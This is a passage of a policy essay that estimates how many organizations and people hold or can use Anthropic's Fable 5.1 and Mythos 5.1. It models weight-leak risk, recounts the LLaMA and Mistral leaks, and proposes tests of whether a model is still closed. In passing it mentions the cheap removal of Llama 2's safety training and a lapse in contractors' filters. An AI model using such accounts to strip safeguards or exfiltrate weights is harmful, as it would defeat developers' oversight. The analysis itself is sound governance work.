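| Evaluators and government testers | Unrestricted use | Mythos 5.1 | 2 / 3 / 5 | 10 / 30 / 60 | Two stated by Anthropic; others inferred |
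| **Total, permission view** | | Both | 2 / 2 / 3 | 20 / 170 / 3,000, plus any authorized people at hosts | |
| **Total, reach view** | | Both | 3 / 4 / 7 | 220 / 1,100 / 6,000 | |
| **Total, use view** | | Mythos 5.1 | 23 / 44 / 66 | 380 / 4,000 / 8,400 | |
| **Total, every grade** | | Both | 25 / 47 / 72 | 580 / 5,000 / 11,400 | |

The figures for Anthropic's staff are the earlier estimates, and the totals count Anthropic once. The total across all grades also counts each employee once, on the assumption that everyone with access to the weights can also avoid the safeguards. The totals for people are rounded.

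The custody row illustrates the formula. Amazon gets a probability of 1 because Amazon and Anthropic both say Bedrock offers the model. Google gets 0.9 because Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 through Google's cloud and very probably runs it there. Microsoft and SpaceXAI rent machines to Anthropic, but it is unclear which models run on them, so each gets 0.4. Nscale and Lambda get 0.2 each because their contracts run until 2033 and 2034, and the two companies may not have delivered much by September. The probabilities add up to 3.1, or about three companies. The low figure includes only Amazon and Google, and the high figure includes all six.

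No host publishes the number of people who could get at the weights, so the table uses assumed values of 100, 300 or 500 people per company, in line with the earlier guess of hundreds at Amazon. The middle figure is therefore 3.1 × 300 = 930. The high figure of 3,000 matches the top of Habryka's range, but this is a coincidence of round numbers and doesn't support either estimate.

In the table, "a few dozen" partner organizations means between 20 and 60, with an average of 10, 25 or 50 users each. The middle figure for evaluators includes METR, Frontier Design Group and the government testers at CAISI. Anthropic has not confirmed that CAISI used Mythos 5.1, though it promised government partners expanded early access. The high figure allows for two more agencies.

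On the permission view, Amazon counts as a holder alongside Anthropic because it has permission to copy the model for Bedrock. The high figure also includes Google, in case it has similar permission. The people at Amazon and Google who are authorized to work with the weights should be counted too, but there is no good basis for estimating how many there are. Karnofsky thought there were fewer of them than at Anthropic.

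Amazon may still be counted twice. If it is also an approved partner for Mythos 5.1, the number of organizations for every grade falls by one. The number of people stays the same unless some of Amazon's Bedrock engineers also use Mythos.

The low and high totals would be right only if every estimate erred in the same direction, so the true number is probably well inside the range. Secret agreements or another lapse like the one involving contractors could still push it above the high total, because neither is included in the estimates.

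Most of the uncertainty comes from a few guesses. In the use view, Anthropic's own employees make up about three quarters of the middle figure for people. If only 300 of them could avoid the safeguards, the total would drop from about 4,000 to 1,300. Better information about METR or CAISI would change the total much less. For organizations, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of approved partners. If Anthropic published that number, even without names, the gap between the low and high figures in the use view would shrink from 43 organizations to three.

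## Whether a closed model with many holders is still closed

The middle estimates for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were 47 organizations and about 5,000 people across all grades of holding. Whether a model with that many holders is still closed depends partly on how much each additional holder raises the risk of a leak, and partly on what "closed" means.

### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose that each person who could leak the weights has the same small chance, p, of doing so in a given year, and that one person's behaviour doesn't affect anyone else's. The chance that a particular person does not leak them is 1 − p. The chance that none of N people does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is

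1 − (1 − p)^N

In his dispute with Karnofsky, Habryka expected 50 to 100 people to have access and feared that the number was 2,000 to 3,000, so 75 and 2,500 are good values of N to test. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 0.7% with 75 people and 22% with 2,500. If p is 1 in 100,000, the chance with 2,500 people falls to about 2.5%. These values of p are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

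While the result is small, it is close to N times p, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk. The risk also accumulates over time. If Alder, the invented developer, gives access to 100 people in one year, 200 in the next and 400 in the third, the total is 700 person-years. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the chance of a leak over the three years is about 6.8%.

### Grimes's estimate of p

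Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated a similar p for people who keep secrets. He wanted to show that a very large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out by now. He took three real scandals and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. He then calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

| Scandal | People | Years until exposure | Lowest p per person per year |
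|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Both illustrative values fall between his lowest and highest estimates, but the range is too wide to be of much use:

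| p per person per year | Risk with 75 people | Risk with 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 245,000 (Grimes's lowest) | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.07% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 22% |
| 1 in 4,100 (Grimes's highest) | 1.8% | 46% |

Critics found a mathematical error within days. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that some of Grimes's curves went down over time, although the probability that a secret has already come out cannot fall. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula that March. The error affected only groups whose size changes, and his conclusions had assumed a constant size.

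The objections to Grimes's data are more serious. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, argued that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one result was more than 50 times the other two. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest in his calculations.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that Grimes studied only conspiracies that were exposed. Nobody can count the ones that stayed secret, and leaving them out makes p too high. Grimes also counted entire institutions, a choice he made deliberately to keep his estimates low. For the PRISM case he used the whole NSA staff of 30,000, and if only 300 of them knew about the program, p would be 100 times higher. It is not clear which of these two opposite errors is larger.

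Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. They worked for or with the institution and found out about it. This gives some support to the reach view, under which people without permission also count.

But leaking a secret is much easier than leaking a model. A whistleblower needs only a conversation or a few documents, while someone who leaks weights has to get perhaps a terabyte of data past the developer's controls. The whistleblowers also wanted to stop something they thought was wrong, and most people with access to weights have no such reason to leak them. For well-guarded weights, p is therefore probably well below Grimes's highest estimate, though criminals and governments might pay a great deal for the files, which could raise p.

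### Why a head count can mislead

The formula assigns every holder the same risk, but holders differ greatly in what they can copy. Suppose 20 of Alder's employees can copy the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a year. The total risk is 2.0%. Adding 1,000 technicians who can touch the locked machines but can't read the files, each with a 1 in a million chance, would multiply the number of holders under the reach view by 51 but raise the risk only to 2.1%. Adding ten more employees who can copy the weights instead would raise it to 3.0%.

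Most people on the use view's list add nothing to this risk, because they have no file to leak.

The formula also assumes that the risks are independent. If 20 data centers each have an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss is about 18%. If all 20 run the same software and only a flaw in that software could expose the weights, the chance is 1%, and a twenty-first data center would not increase it. Real data centers fall somewhere between these two cases.

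Habryka's scenario of a theft ordered by a cloud executive is another example of linked risks. The danger depends on the decisions of a few executives, so halving the number of technicians would do little to reduce it.

Grimes's model also simplifies by assuming that someone who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to reveal it next year as someone who learned it yesterday. His later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* calls this a "memoryless" process. In practice, a new employee with a false identity is surely more dangerous than a colleague of ten years, so a fast-growing company may have a higher average p.

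A single badly protected copy can add more risk of theft than all the others combined. If a thousand copies each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 1%. That is less than the risk from one copy with a 5% chance of theft. RAND notes that once a model is publicly available, there is no value in securing particular copies of it.

Finally, the formula leaves out thieves who were never holders. A foreign intelligence service might break in without an insider's help, and then the number of places with a copy and how well each is guarded would matter more than the number of people.

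### The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

The leaks that RAND had counted by 2024 involved models from Meta and Mistral. In both cases, people outside the company had readable files.

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence. Approved researchers could download the weights. The New York Times (2023) reported that the model went to 4,000 researchers outside Meta and that the company soon had more than 100,000 requests for access.

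The model leaked a week after it was announced, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to the entire package on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. BitTorrent users who download a file also pass it on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The source was presumably an approved researcher or somebody who got the files from one.

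In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering the model through an interface instead. The senators argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread. They warned of fraud and malicious software, but the actual uses they listed were fairly minor, such as automating conversations on the dating app Tinder.

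After the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023), and it went on to publish Llama 2. By November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times (Fortune, 2024). Meta makes its money from advertising, so it could afford to give its models away. A company that sells access to its best model would lose much more from a leak.

Far fewer people had access to the Mistral model. In January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. An anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make it, so that it could quickly start work with "a few selected customers", Mensch said in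 a statement quoted by VentureBeat. He did not ask for the files to be removed, but commented on the page that the poster might consider crediting Mistral.

In early tests by users, the leaked model matched or beat Mistral's best published model on most tasks. On one test it beat every language model except GPT-4. Mensch may have been relaxed about the leak because the company already had a newer model.

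These cases only weakly support the idea that a short list keeps a model safe, since Mistral's list had only a few customers. They suggest that p can be very high when outsiders have unprotected files. If 4,000 researchers had LLaMA for a week before it leaked, they held it for about 77 person-years in total. If we also assume, as Grimes does, a 50% chance of a leak by then, p was about 1 in 110 per person per year, nearly 40 times his highest estimate. The true figure could be lower, because LLaMA was chosen as an example because it leaked. It could also be higher, since some of the 4,000 may have received the files only after the leak.

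The researchers also had less reason to be careful than Anthropic's hosts do. They had no large contract to lose, and many probably thought Meta should have published the model anyway.

### Confirmed thefts since then

No developer or government appears to have confirmed a theft or leak of a closed frontier model's weights since the Mistral case. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview in 2026 could query it but took no files.

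This record is encouraging, but it doesn't narrow the range for p much. Suppose three leading developers each had 170 people with access to the weights, the middle estimate for Anthropic, for two and a half years. That is 1,275 person-years without a known leak. If p were 1 in 425, the chance of no leak in that time would be only 5%, so a p much above 1 in 400 is unlikely for these employees. But the record is almost equally likely whether p is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the risk for a large group differs greatly between those two values.

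This calculation also assumes that the public would hear about a theft. The two known leaks became public because somebody posted the files online. A government that stole a model would want to use it quietly, and the developer might never notice the theft or might keep it secret. So the record is better evidence that nobody has made a closed frontier model public than that nobody has stolen one.

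### Three tests of closedness

One way to define a closed model is by what its developer can still do. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer hosting its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off users and retire the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. Three tests cover most of these powers: whether the developer can monitor use, update safeguards and withdraw access.

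A holder that fails the second test can remove existing safeguards as well as ignore new ones. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. On the third test, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 in 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and reuploaded it elsewhere.

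Because the developer can lose its powers over one copy and keep them over another, the tests apply to each group of holders separately.

| Holder | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it update safeguards? | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone has already taken a copy |
| Approved partners and evaluators who query Mythos 5.1 | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
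| Amazon, as host of Fable 5.1 | Only with Amazon's help | With Amazon's help | It can end sales, but Amazon has to delete the copies |
| Microsoft, as licensee of OpenAI's models | Probably not on Microsoft's own service | Only if Microsoft agrees | Probably not while the licence lasts |
| A customer with a sealed, disconnected system | Very little | Only if the customer installs them | Only if the system needs a key that expires |
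| Los Alamos, with a disconnected copy of o3 | Only through what the laboratory reports | Only in person | No |
| Anyone with a leaked copy | No | No | No |

On these tests, Mythos 5.1 is closed to its approved partners, even though they can do things with it that the public can't. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that it could withdraw a model, when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

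Monitoring is the weak point for these users, because Anthropic stores no data from some of them. The eleven-month lapse in the contractors' filters also showed that a developer can fail to use its powers, so it would be better to ask whether the developer actually monitors a group than whether it could.

Hosts are a borderline case. Anthropic can't enter Amazon's accounts, so Anthropic passes the tests only because Amazon cooperates. Amazon has strong reasons to cooperate, including its large stake in Anthropic and the need to keep its other customers' trust. But if the two companies fell out, Anthropic would fail the tests, even with no change to the machines.

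OpenAI has no direct control over the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, so the model is clearly open with respect to that laboratory. It is still not open to the public, and guards and a classified network probably protect the copy better than most commercial hosts could. But OpenAI's promises about how it controls its models don't fully apply there.

By this definition, LLaMA stopped being closed on the day the first researcher downloaded it. Although Meta had not published the weights and most people could not use the model at all, LLaMA failed all three tests because Meta could not monitor the researchers' copies, update them or take them back. That classification seems right, given that the weights leaked a week later.

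The tests have one large gap because the developer may be wrong about who has a copy. If a foreign intelligence service had secretly stolen Fable 5.1, Anthropic would still pass every test for every holder it knew about.

### Closed as the name of a privileged list

A sceptic could say that all this is too generous to the developers. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. When a company calls a model closed, people take it to mean that only the company has it.
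2. In fact other companies store copies, and dozens of approved organizations use the model with fewer safeguards.
3. These organizations differ from everyone else mainly in that somebody chose them.
4. Therefore "closed" means only that most people are not on the list.

The first two steps are broadly right, and the third is partly right. Anthropic vets its partners for security and legitimate need, but for some months it also restricted the newest Mythos models to selected US organizations. A hospital in Canada may need Mythos 5.1 as much as a hospital in Ohio and be just as trustworthy, but the Canadian hospital gains nothing from Anthropic's ability to cut off the one in Ohio.

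The conclusion doesn't follow, however, because having a password to a model is different from having its files. A developer can revoke passwords in an afternoon, but it can't reliably take back files once people have them. A definition that treats Mythos 5.1's partners like LLaMA's 4,000 researchers leaves out this difference, which matters most for security.

The sceptic has a stronger case about fairness. A developer's control over access doesn't show that the right people are on the list or that they were chosen fairly. Toh and Jain think developers should not decide this alone. They would sort AI systems into three tiers by capability and risk, and reserve the top tier for vetted organizations whose use is recorded. Regulators or an independent body would define the tiers and oversee who gets access. The top tier would still be a privileged list, but the criteria would be public, and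 an excluded organization could cite them.

It is accurate to call Fable 5.1 closed, though its hosts may be an exception. But it is misleading to suggest that only Anthropic has the model. A developer could avoid misleading people by stating which powers it keeps and over whom.

### How soon published models catch up

Even a perfectly guarded model stays exclusive for only a limited time, because other developers publish the weights of models that are nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since then. In early 2024, about ten months after GPT-4's release, users found that the leaked Mistral model was second only to GPT-4 on one test. Mistral had built that model on weights Meta had published.

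If the lag is still about three months, anyone with enough chips could run a rough equivalent of Fable 5.1 by December 2026. The number of holders of Anthropic's model wouldn't matter then, at least to anyone who only wanted that level of ability.

A short lag also limits the damage from a leak. With 2,500 people and a p of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak in a year is 22%, but the chance of one in the first three months is about 6%. A leak after that would give most thieves little that they couldn't download legally. (A rival developer might still want the files, to study how Anthropic's models work.)

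The three-month lag is an average, and the lag for the most dangerous abilities could be much longer or shorter. Developers of published models may match the frontier on popular tests sooner than on rarer skills, such as writing exploits or planning laboratory work, which are the skills Anthropic restricts. On some narrow tasks there may be no gap, as when Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5.

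Closed frontier models will continue to exist even if each one loses its lead quickly, because developers keep replacing them. Anthropic, for example, had replaced Fable 5.1 by November. A developer protects a head start of a few months, which it renews with each new model. That head start can still be valuable. It let Project Glasswing's partners look for flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.
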